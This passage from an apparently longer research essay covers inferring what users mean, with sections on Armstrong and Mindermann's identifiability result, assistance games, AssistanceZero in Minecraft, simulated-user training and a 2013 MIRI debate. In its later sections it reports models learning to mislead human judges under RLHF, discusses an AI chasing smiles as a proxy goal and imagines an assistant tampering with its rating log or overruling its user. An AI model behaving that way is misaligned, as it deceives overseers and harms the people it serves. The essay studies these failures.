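
The same goes for the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a person values something the longer she has to wait for it. Suppose a user puts up with one unit of clutter today to keep a file she will need in a year. If she discounts the future by 1% a day, the file must be worth at least 39 units to her. If she discounts it by 0.1% a day, the minimum is 1.4 units, so a small change in the assumed discount factor changes the result about 27-fold.

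These are worst cases. A prior that treats extreme hidden values as unlikely would rule out many of them. Skalse and Abate, citing work by Cao and colleagues, report that evidence from several environments narrows the ambiguity further. Simulated people help here because developers can switch off the recycle bin and watch what the same person does.

### Mistakes and preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't work out what a person wants even if it knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation. An ideal simulated human would provide about this much information.

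They treat a person's behaviour as the result of her reward function and a *planner*, which stands for everything that turns her wants into actions, including her skill, forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. The AI observes only the behaviour. Any reward function will fit it, because there is always some planner that would produce the same behaviour from that reward function.

Consider a worker who deletes her old drafts and a signed contract along with them:

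| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The drafts gone and the contract kept | Fairly well, but she overlooks things |
| Fully rational | Exactly what she did, including losing the contract | She always picks the best option |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of what she did | She always picks the worst option |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | She acts this way whatever she wants |

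Each reading can be extended to cover everything else she does, so all four predict the same behaviour in every situation, but a helpful assistant would act very differently depending on which is true. If she is fully rational, it would delete the next contract too, and if she is anti-rational, it would undo all her work. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on a result by Everitt and colleagues, add that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits her behaviour will make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

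Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the fully rational, indifferent or anti-rational readings. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Since running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behaviour, this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The fully rational reading is only slightly longer than that, because it adds one line that gives 1 point for doing whatever she would do and 0 for anything else. The indifferent reading is about as short, and the anti-rational reading adds only two minus signs to the fully rational one.

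The sensible reading must also specify which of her actions are errors and how large each error is. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the number was the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's errors would need a great many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which choices are rational, so her behaviour alone can't determine which of her actions are errors. This argument is informal and ends in a conjecture. Even without it there is a problem, because reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible reading produces a reading that fits just as well and is almost exactly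 as short.

The authors acknowledge a loophole. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so someone could devise a language in which the sensible reading has the shortest program. But choosing that language would amount to telling the AI the answer.

Developers assume from the start that people are roughly rational, which excludes readings such as the one in which the office worker hates everything she does. A language model's training data also includes countless remarks about things people did by accident. The result shows that the choices alone can't exclude these readings, so an assumption has to. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* and argue that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. The anti-rational reading is easy to dismiss, but it is much harder to decide for each deleted file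 whether the sensible or the fully rational reading is right.

### Using the wrong model of people

Boltzmann rationality is itself a crude assumption of this kind. Skalse and Abate worked out how far real behaviour can depart from it before the inferred reward function goes wrong. If developers only need to know which action is best, behaviour can depart fairly far, as long as in each situation the person takes every action some of the time and the best one most often. If the reward function also has to rank all the inferior courses of action correctly, developers can safely get only β wrong. If they assume perfect rationality instead, any departure from it can make the inferred reward function wrong.

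So random slips have little effect on the inferred preferences. If a worker deletes a contract one time in ten, the model will still infer that she wants to keep contracts. But the inference goes wrong when the most common choice is a mistake. If most people in her position forget that a folder contains legal records, they will usually delete the whole folder, and the model will infer that they want the records gone. Catching these shared oversights is a large part of what a DWIM AI is supposed to do.

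Even an error in β can matter in practice. It scales all the inferred values by the same factor, which doesn't change their order, but an assistant also has to weigh them against penalties that developers have set separately, such as the penalty for interrupting the user. If the inferred values are ten times too small, the assistant will ask questions too rarely.

Another common error is to misjudge which options a person is choosing between. If the assistant assumes that the worker knew she could move files to an archive, her decision to delete them looks like a preference for having them destroyed, when she may never have noticed the archive button. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found that misjudging the choices open to a person can be catastrophic in some cases. They also describe experiments by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that a wrong behavioural model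 can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, but the errors became smaller as the model improved.

### The prospect-theory exchange

Yudkowsky gave a short example of the problem in the 2013 discussion. According to *prospect theory*, a description of human choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Yudkowsky imagined a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which studies people to manipulate them. It would learn about their aversion to losses because that helps predict their behavior. But he argued that it would have no reason to ask, "What would this person's utility function look like if not for prospect theory?" (A utility function is much the same as a reward function.) He called asking this a very primitive example of what a safe AI might have to do.

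Steinhardt thought that an AI would predict people better if it distinguished their reasons for agreeing to something, such as careful thought or an emotional appeal. A person's actual desires would then be among the AI's concepts, perhaps one of a thousand, with nothing to mark them as special. Whether an AI would form such a concept is a separate question, but Steinhardt and Yudkowsky were close to agreement on what matters for the learning step. Steinhardt said that an AI cannot work out which values to have from information about the world alone. Yudkowsky said that with beliefs "reality bites back". A wrong belief makes an AI's predictions fail, but an AI that mistakes a bias for a preference can go on predicting perfectly.

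Suppose an old draft is worth 1 unit to a user and the disk space it takes up is worth 1.5. Deleting the draft would leave her better off. But if losses count double for her, deleting it feels like losing 2 to gain 1.5, so she keeps it. An AI that assumed she had no bias would conclude that the draft was worth more than 1.5 to her.

For a controlled comparison, the developers return the simulated user to her earlier state and put the draft in the recycle bin, so that she now has to decide whether to restore it. Restoring it means gaining 1 and losing 1.5 units of space, a loss that feels like 3, so she leaves it in the bin. The AI can now reject the explanation that she simply values the draft highly, since she would then have restored it.

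But it still can't tell whether she has made a mistake. Perhaps she dislikes having her arrangements disturbed, and each change loses her 1 unit of peace of mind. Then deleting the draft gains her 1.5 and loses her 2, while restoring it gains her 1 and loses her 2.5, so she makes the same choices as before. A good assistant would delete the draft if loss aversion is a bias she would like to be free of, but leave it where it is if she cares about being left undisturbed. Repeating the experiment a million times would establish that her choice depends on where the draft starts, but not which of the two assistants she wants.

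The comparison also depends on the simulation reacting to the change of setting as a person would. Park and colleagues' simulated people overreacted to changes in wording, so the real user might not behave this way.

### Supplying what the choices leave out

Developers have to make some assumption about human error, so they might as well state it openly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches. One is to write known biases into the behavioural model. For example, people tend to give extra weight to the present, so someone who keeps putting off sorting her files doesn't necessarily like clutter. This works for biases that psychologists have measured, but someone still has to decide that each one is a bias.

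The other approach is to learn the behavioural model from data. If developers know what people want in some cases, they can learn what mistakes those people make and use that model in other cases. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps. Simulated people seem well suited to this approach because developers can assign their goals and observe their mistakes, but those mistakes come from the simulator and may not match the ones real people make. For example, a simulated worker who knows too much may rarely overlook a legal record.

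A wrong label can harm the user, because an AI that mistakes her errors for preferences repeats them on her behalf, and one that mistakes her preferences for errors has a reason to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an AI trying to maximise an irrational person's reward would often do best by taking control away from her.

Developers can also combine several kinds of evidence. What a user says about her choices, what she corrects and what she later tries to recover can all mislead, but in different ways, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than another thousand choices of the same kind. Developers could ask the simulated user directly whether she meant to delete the contract. Her answer is useful if people generally recognise their own mistakes, but it is also behaviour, and the AI needs an assumption to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people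 are partly blind to their own biases, and that what they say about their values can depend on the order of the questions.

They also suggest looking at how a decision comes about. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that almost certainly wins, although Bob is betting as if his were better. She calls his bet. She may have worked out the odds from the cards and want his money. Or she may have judged from his confidence that he will win, and want to lose to flatter him. Either goal leads her to call, but through different steps. In principle, one could trace those steps in an emulated brain. If a language model plays Alice, its steps might bear no relation to how a person decides.

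### Modelling what the user believes

Some mistakes are easier to correct for because they come from the person having the facts wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a well-known case in which an AI was supposed to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from a video, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. An AI that knew the judges believed they had seen a grasp could infer that they were rewarding grasping.

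Lang and Forré treat a judgement as a sum over features of the outcome:

rating = the sum, over all features, of (how far the person believes the feature is present × how much she likes it)

Suppose a user values freed disk space at 1 point per gigabyte and the loss of a contract at −50 points. The assistant frees 10 gigabytes but destroys a contract. She doesn't notice the loss and gives a rating of 10, although the true value to her is −40. An AI that already knows how she values disk space and assumes she saw everything will conclude that she doesn't mind losing a contract. An AI that models what she believes happened will conclude only that 10 gigabytes are worth 10 points to her.

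That is better, but the AI still cannot infer how she values a lost contract, because she has never rated an outcome in which she believed one was lost. If she hears that a cleanup freed 5 gigabytes and lost a contract, and rates it −45, the AI can work out that the lost contract counts for −50. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the judge's beliefs vary enough, across everything she has rated, to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

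Developers could easily arrange this variety with simulated users, who will react to any report they receive. The belief model is the method's weak point, because nobody has a list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré therefore propose a looser stand-in that can represent everything the true model could, and suggest building it from an existing large AI model. Their paper is theoretical and mostly assumes that people can put an exact number on what they see. The method also covers only errors that come from false beliefs, and the user who can't bring herself to delete an old draft may not have any.

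### Staying unsure

The remaining safeguard is for the AI to keep a range of hypotheses and consider all of them when it acts. An assistant that is 77% sure the user wants her backups can leave them alone or ask her. *Assistance games* make this uncertainty part of the AI's task.

Uncertainty protects the user only if the possibilities considered include the correct one. The developers who reached odds of seven billion to one started out uncertain, but they left out the possibility that the simulator ignored the user's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann, citing Milli and colleagues, warn that a mistaken model of what people want can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

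Some of the uncertainty will remain however many simulated answers the AI sees. Suppose one hypothesis treats a choice as a slip and another treats it as a preference. If every possible answer is as likely under one as under the other, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. An AI that accounts for this will keep leaving certain files alone, or asking about them, long after its developers have run out of new questions for the simulated users.

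## Training assistants with simulated users

In the experiment closest to the proposal, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used simulated players to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, then tested it with real players. Other researchers have trained chat assistants with language models that play the user. Some of these assistants became more helpful to real people, while one did no better than before training.

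### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal that only the person can see. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. It tries to maximise

expected return = the average of (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

where Rₜ is the shared reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. The average covers the possible goals as well as the ways the game might go. So the assistant does well by starting with actions that suit many goals, and by watching or asking when different goals call for different actions.

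In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the user's real goal, so it can't score well just by making its work look good, as it could if it were trained on human approval. Calculating the score requires knowing that goal, so it helps that developers can assign goals to simulated users.

Before this work, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

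### A house that only the player can see

Laidlaw and colleagues' game is played in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a house from a collection that people made when researchers asked them to build any house they liked. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The player sees the house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks placed so far and the player's actions. They can't talk to each other. Placing or breaking a block earns both of them 1 point if it brings the building closer to the blueprint, and loses them 1 point if it takes the building further away.

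If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, it can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from placing it. Considering that block alone, it should place it whenever p is above one half. The assistant needs little knowledge of the goal for some jobs, such as digging out a foundation the player has outlined, but much more for decorations.

A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The basic version contributed 0% of the house, and the best-tuned version 7%. The best-tuned version was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by doing the work itself and stopping the player from acting.

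Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network reads the history of the game and estimates which block belongs in each cell, what the player will do next, which of the assistant's actions look promising, and how many points are still to come. The assistant uses these estimates to search ahead, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go:

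1. It tries a promising action in its internal model of the game.
2. It samples a reaction from its prediction of the player's behaviour.
3. It updates its guess about the house in light of that reaction and estimates the points.
4. It continues from the new position, and after many such runs it favours the first action that the search chose most often.

In step 3 it doesn't have to settle on one house, because it averages over all of them:

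estimated reward = the sum, over possible houses, of (probability of the house × reward if that house is the goal)

Suppose it gives a cell a 70% chance of being stone, 20% of being wood and 10% of staying empty. Placing stone is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, and placing wood is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points.

The first simulated player completed 71% of a house on its own, placing or breaking blocks 200 times. With AssistanceZero's help, it needed only 158 of these actions, and together they completed 80% of the house, with the assistant building 27 percentage points of that. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search seems to have mattered mainly for learning. A version of the assistant with no memory of earlier moves contributed nothing, which suggests that the full assistant was inferring the house from what the player had done.

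### Making the simulated players

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated players. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build the house as efficiently as they could, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption about human choice described in the previous section. Three others learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 games, half of which the people played alone and half with an experienced player as their assistant. The last three used a method called piKL, which searches for high-scoring actions but favours those that are likely under the imitation model.

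The table compares four of them with real players. Its second column shows the typical probability that each model gave to a real player's next action, calculated from the published prediction scores on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

| Simulated player | Probability given to the real action | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.0005% | 96% | 100% |
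| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 15% | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all recordings | 14% | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The efficient players were far too fast and behaved nothing like people. The imitator predicted single actions best but fell behind when it played alone, because its small errors accumulated. Centaur had a similar weakness in the slot-machine game. piKL was slightly less accurate than the imitator but built at roughly human speed. That match is partly due to tuning, since the researchers could adjust how closely piKL followed the imitation model. With other settings, it completed from 36% to 60% of the house in five minutes.

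They then trained an assistant with each simulated player and tested each assistant with all eight players. The assistants trained with efficient players did worst, and those trained with piKL players did best overall. Every simulated player had a correct blueprint, so the difference came from how they pursued the goal. This is practical evidence that a wrong behavioural model can spoil the inference, as discussed in the previous section.

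### Sixteen real players

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant much as chatbots are trained in their early stages. It first learned to predict a simulated player's actions in 10,000 games, then to imitate the human assistant in the recordings. This assistant helped very little. For example, one of the piKL players needed 245 actions alone, 241 with this assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The researchers did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback because it is hard to judge a single Minecraft move in isolation.

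Sixteen people then built houses that the assistant had never seen. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

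This is a small example of acting on what a user means, because a user who breaks one block hasn't explicitly said anything about the others. Recordings of five people were enough to train an assistant that could do this for people who weren't in the recordings.

But the researchers had made the learning step easier than it would be in an office. They gave the real players blueprints too, so every player's goal was one the assistant could represent, and they wrote the scoring rule themselves. The assistant had to find one house among 10⁴⁰⁰, but it never had to learn what makes a house good. It also didn't have to decide whether something a person kept doing was a mistake or a preference, because the blueprint determined which it was.

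### Teaching chat assistants to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language, with messages in place of moves and a written task description in place of the blueprint. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Other researchers had already built much of this setup.

Language models replaced human judges before they were used to simulate users. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare answers against written principles, and used its judgments instead of human labels for harmlessness. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois and colleagues used models in place of the crowd workers who choose between two answers. These models only judged answers, whereas a user simulator is given a goal and takes part in the conversation.

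Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used such a simulator to teach a small model, Mistral 7B, to ask clarifying questions. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas, and the researchers combined them with 550 everyday requests to make 25,500 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 also wrote an ideal answer, with the persona in view. The small model saw only the request. It could put up to three questions to a larger model, Mixtral, that played the persona. The researchers ran ten such conversations per training pair and scored each one:

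score of a conversation = log probability that the original model gives to the ideal answer after that conversation

They trained the small model on the best of the ten conversations and then repeated the process. A question therefore counted as useful if its answer made the ideal response easier to predict. The model also had to practise answering, or it forgot how and kept asking questions. Training it directly on GPT-4's ideal answers failed too. Those answers contained personal details that had never come up in the conversation, so the model learned to make such details up.

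After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original's on 72% of tasks. That fell to 65% and 62% when two other models simulated the user. No real users took part, and GPT-4 wrote the personas and the ideal answers as well as judging the results. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist in the Andes who corresponds with an anonymous stranger. When she asks how to prepare for a job interview, the ideal answer tells her to expect surprises, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A real user would probably prefer advice about the interview itself. The 72% therefore measures how well the trained model draws out the details GPT-4 would include in a personalised answer.

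*CollabLLM* went further and tested its assistant on people. In that work, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) scored each reply by what happened later in the conversation. For every candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini played the user for a few more turns, and the reply's score was

average over simulated continuations of (task success − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated user asks for a blog post. If the assistant writes one immediately, the conversation scores 0.8 when it has guessed her wishes correctly and 0.2 when it hasn't. Asking a question first always scores 0.7. If the assistant guesses correctly half the time, writing immediately scores 0.5 on average, so training favours asking. But if the simulated user puts nearly everything she wants into her first message, the guess might be right 90% of the time. Writing immediately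 then scores 0.74 on average, so training favours writing immediately. How often the assistant learns to ask therefore depends on how the simulated user writes.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents, code and mathematics. Their baseline was the same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the version that did best on most measures raised the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of code that passed its tests from 11% to 13%. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

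Then 201 crowd workers each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. In the CollabLLM group, 57% rated the finished document "very good", against 39% for the original model. Writers took longest with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, and one of them complained of hearing the same questions repeatedly. So training with a simulator had taught the assistant something about when to ask questions, although a CollabLLM user also complained of having to repeat information.

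### Where simulated users differ from real ones

Since 2026, several teams have checked how well such simulators match real users in conversation. The largest of these comparisons is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flight bookings and shop orders. The benchmark normally has a language model play the customer. Zhou and colleagues gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulators, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Some of the clearest differences were:

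| Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
| Order numbers and similar details per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Turns that switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer may say only that she needs help with a return. Simulated customers are also more patient. One real customer wrote "This is ridiculous" and demanded that the agent waive a fee, whereas a simulated one is more likely to say "On second thought" and try giving its email address instead. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite and more hesitant than real ones, who were blunt and often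 emotional about service failures.

Users' corrections may matter most for a DWIM assistant. The Minecraft assistant learned how high to build a wall because the player broke a block. A simulated user who works around a mistake without objecting gives the assistant no such signal, and may teach it that the mistake was acceptable. The evidence on this point is rough, because Zhou and colleagues counted accusing words and changes of approach across whole conversations, not only after errors.

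These differences make the agent's job easier. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulator. The automatic scoring also often disagreed with people's judgments. τ-bench gives 1 point if the database ends up in exactly the expected state and 0 otherwise, but people judged 71% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and a third of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this mismatch may come from known faults in the benchmark's tasks, but an assistant trained on these scores would learn a different goal from its users'.

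A simulator's accuracy also depends on whom it simulates. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with Americans only 39% of the time. On tasks where it had failed with simulated users in all five attempts, it succeeded with 31% of Americans, though some improvement was to be expected because the researchers had picked those tasks for their failures. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also helped the second group less often, in 39% of conversations compared with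 51%.

Prompting a simulator to act more naturally can make it less like a human. Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into a prompt for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7.

### Simulators that learn from real conversations

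A simulator could have all these faults and still be good enough to train with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) tested this by training the same assistant several times, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model with extra training on what people typed in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT's models. Each simulator received a summary of what a real user had wanted, which the assistant couldn't see. After each conversation, two other language models that could see the summary scored the assistant.

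Afterwards, 283 people wrote blog posts, creative pieces and personal statements with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time.

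The developers could not have seen this by testing with the role-playing simulator. When it played the user, the untrained assistant scored 68.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, the role-play-trained assistant 88.5 and the WildChat-trained assistant 88.7. The difference appeared only when the WildChat simulator played the user. The role-play-trained assistant, which had learned to deal with one unusually cooperative simulated user, then scored 72.9, and the WildChat-trained assistant scored 82.5.

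Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-playing simulator. Giving it real opening messages and varied personalities helped, but the WildChat simulator still produced better assistants on a benchmark of real requests. Using a larger model for role-play made no significant difference. With the WildChat simulator, the trained assistant beat the untrained one 68% of the time when the simulator had 14 billion parameters and 75% when it had 32 billion. The WildChat simulator's advantage over role-play was largest in creative writing and editing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. That makes sense if realistic users mainly teach an assistant to work out what somebody wants, since that is usually clear in a maths problem.

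These results are hard to reconcile with those of CollabLLM, in which Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing language model as the simulator. The two studies used different models, and Wu and colleagues scored individual replies by their simulated consequences, often against a known target such as a published article. They also compared ratings from separate groups of people, while Suh and colleagues asked each person to choose between two replies. So training with a role-playing simulator can help real people, but good scores in simulation don't show that it has.

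A second tension is with the results of Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8b, which also learned from WildChat, scored only 62.0 on their similarity scale, below most general-purpose models, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They attribute this to its limited ability to follow the detailed instructions in their tasks. A simulator that has learned how people chat may still be bad at playing a customer with a particular order and complaint. The office worker with her project files is more like that customer than like someone chatting, so to simulate her, developers would need recordings of people giving such requests to real agents.

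### How far the gains reach

Training with simulated users has therefore helped real people build houses in Minecraft and write short texts. The gains were moderate, and in both settings the person could see the result and correct it. The office worker, however, may not discover for a year that a signed contract is missing. By then it would be too late to correct the assistant, and her rating of its work would not reflect the loss.

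The penalty for a mistake was also small. Under the Minecraft scoring rule, placing a block raises the expected score whenever the block is more likely right than wrong. With the invented rewards from the first section, deleting a file without asking is worthwhile only if the chance that it is a legal record is below 1 in 10,000. An assistant's estimates can therefore be good enough for placing blocks but useless for deciding whether to delete files. If it treats a risk of 1 in 100 as 1 in 10,000, the error will rarely change which blocks it places, but it will lead the assistant to delete legal records.

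Developers could use the harsher scoring rule in the assistance game. They could fill simulated folders with contracts, subtract 1,000 points for each one lost, and train the assistant to look more carefully and ask more often. Its caution would then depend on how often simulated users forget to mention a contract and how they react when it disappears. The comparisons with real users suggest that current simulated users would mention the contract too readily and complain too little about losing it.

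## From predicting what people say to doing what they mean

Even if the simulated users were perfect and the assistant did well with every one of them, two more things would have to be true before the office worker could rely on it. First, the assistant must have formed a concept of what she meant that is distinct from what she will accept without complaint. Second, that concept must control what the assistant does. Otherwise, it could correctly answer that she would want a signed contract kept, and then delete the contract anyway.

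AI safety researchers were arguing about both questions a decade before language models made experiments possible, and the experiments have only partly settled them.

### What an AI learns from predicting approval

In the 2013 conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt both expected a capable AI to predict people well, but they disagreed about which concepts it would need to do so. Yudkowsky called a category *natural* if an AI would form it anyway in order to make predictions. For example, an AI that has seen three things of some kind may have to predict what the fourth will be like, and it will predict badly if it groups things badly. His example of an unnatural category was personhood in the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. An AI could know everything about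 her brain without having to decide whether she was a person, because the answer depends on what one values.

He thought "what people want" was unnatural in the same way. An AI that predicts people would form a category of things humans agree with, "but it'll include all the ways you fool humans". Muehlhauser gave the example of framing effects, where people respond differently to the same offer when it is worded differently. An AI that left such effects out would be worse at predicting approval.

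The office worker's assistant would have this problem if it learned from her approvals of deletion lists. She approves a list of forty old drafts. She also approves a list of four hundred files with a signed contract at line 312, because she stops reading after the first page. If the assistant only needs to predict whether she will click "approve", it can treat the two lists the same way.

Steinhardt thought, as in their exchange about prospect theory, that predicting people well requires separating what they actually want from their other reasons for agreeing. Suppose she approves either list 95% of the time, but her approval of the long one falls to 5% when a summary at the top mentions the contract. An assistant needs to know why she approved only if it has to predict her reaction to summaries. So whether an AI learns the concept from predicting people depends on which predictions it has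 to make.

Yudkowsky granted that the reasons were natural categories. But he expected a very capable AI to model people at a lower level, closer to neuroscience, where it wouldn't need a separate category for what they want. Amodei objected that a crack addict's brain works very differently from that of someone living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would model those two people differently, but not that it would need a general distinction between flourishing and not flourishing. He said the nearest natural category would still apply if the AI directly altered someone's brain to make her feel good. Amodei then suggested that an AI that dealt with people for a long time might need a longer-term concept of what they want, unless it won so quickly that it never had to learn one.

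Developers could build such long dealings into a simulation. They could let the simulated office worker find out a month later that the contract is gone, and record what she then says about the assistant. The difference between what she approved and what she meant would matter for predicting her words, at least for losses she eventually discovers.

Nobody at the meeting discussed a system trained to predict human writing. Such a system has to predict complaints, apologies and sentences that begin "That's not what I meant", so its training data contains many examples of the difference between intent and approval. This favours Steinhardt's view, but Yudkowsky's category reappears when developers then train the system on people's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback on a reading-comprehension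 task and a programming task, then had people judge the answers under time limits. The trained models became better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth later generalized the optimistic view as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Most details of a thing have no effect on anything far away from it, and the details that do can usually be summarized briefly. For example, predicting how a container of gas will affect its surroundings requires its temperature and pressure, not the position of every molecule. The hypothesis is that very different learners, human or artificial, will arrive at much the same summaries because those summaries already exist in the world. If what a person means is a summary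 of this kind, a capable AI will probably have the concept already, and developers only have to find it and use it.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of convergence. It measured how similarly different neural networks arrange the same items, for instance whether two networks treat the same pictures or captions as close neighbours. More capable language models resembled vision models more closely, although the two had learned from different kinds of data. The resemblance was still weak, with a top score of about 0.16 out of 1.

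Even if the hypothesis holds for contracts and trees, it may not hold for concepts that depend on human judgement. In 2013, Yudkowsky named *manipulation* as a concept he didn't expect an AI to form naturally. Muehlhauser added that one might need to know what people would want on full reflection to say what counts as manipulating them. The office worker's intent is probably easier to learn, since she could explain most of it herself. But two learners that agree on every ordinary contract may still disagree about an unsigned one that both parties treat as binding. A DWIM assistant is most likely to go wrong in cases like that.

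### The smiling faces

One of Yudkowsky's examples is about what an AI aims for rather than what it understands. Suppose an AI makes people happy 10,000 times in a row, and this is its only way to make them smile. It then becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it fills the world with pictures of smiling faces without making anyone happier.

Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei thought its model of the world must be very brittle. An AI that can reliably make people smile must have a detailed grasp of what makes them happy, so it would be strange for it to confuse happiness with a picture of a face. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't confused at all. It knew the difference between happiness and smiles and had been after smiles from the start. Its programmers were the ones who had misunderstood, because in all 10,000 trials the two goals had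 led to the same behaviour. (This is the identifiability problem again, with the AI's own goal in place of the user's.)

Amodei also found it odd that anyone would give an AI such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had chosen the goal. The programmers knew only how the AI had behaved, and had inferred the goal they hoped it had. He was afraid of failures in the programmers' understanding of the AI, and was not very worried about failures in the AI's model of the world.

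The same could happen with an assistant trained on satisfaction ratings from simulated office workers. It will tidy folders well as long as that is the only way to earn a high rating. If it later gets access to the log that stores the ratings, or finds out that users give full marks when they can't tell what it deleted, its behaviour will show whether it had learned to tidy folders well or to get high ratings.

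### Why evidence corrects beliefs and not values

Steinhardt asked why values should be any more fragile than beliefs, and Yudkowsky answered that reality "bites back" against wrong beliefs. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in an AI's memory and made the AI believe that things fall upward, its predictions would fail, and the healthy parts of the system could detect the error. If something changed a tenth of its values, no failed prediction would reveal the change to the rest of the system. For example, an assistant that had stopped valuing legal records would delete them, and its predictions about the result would still be correct.

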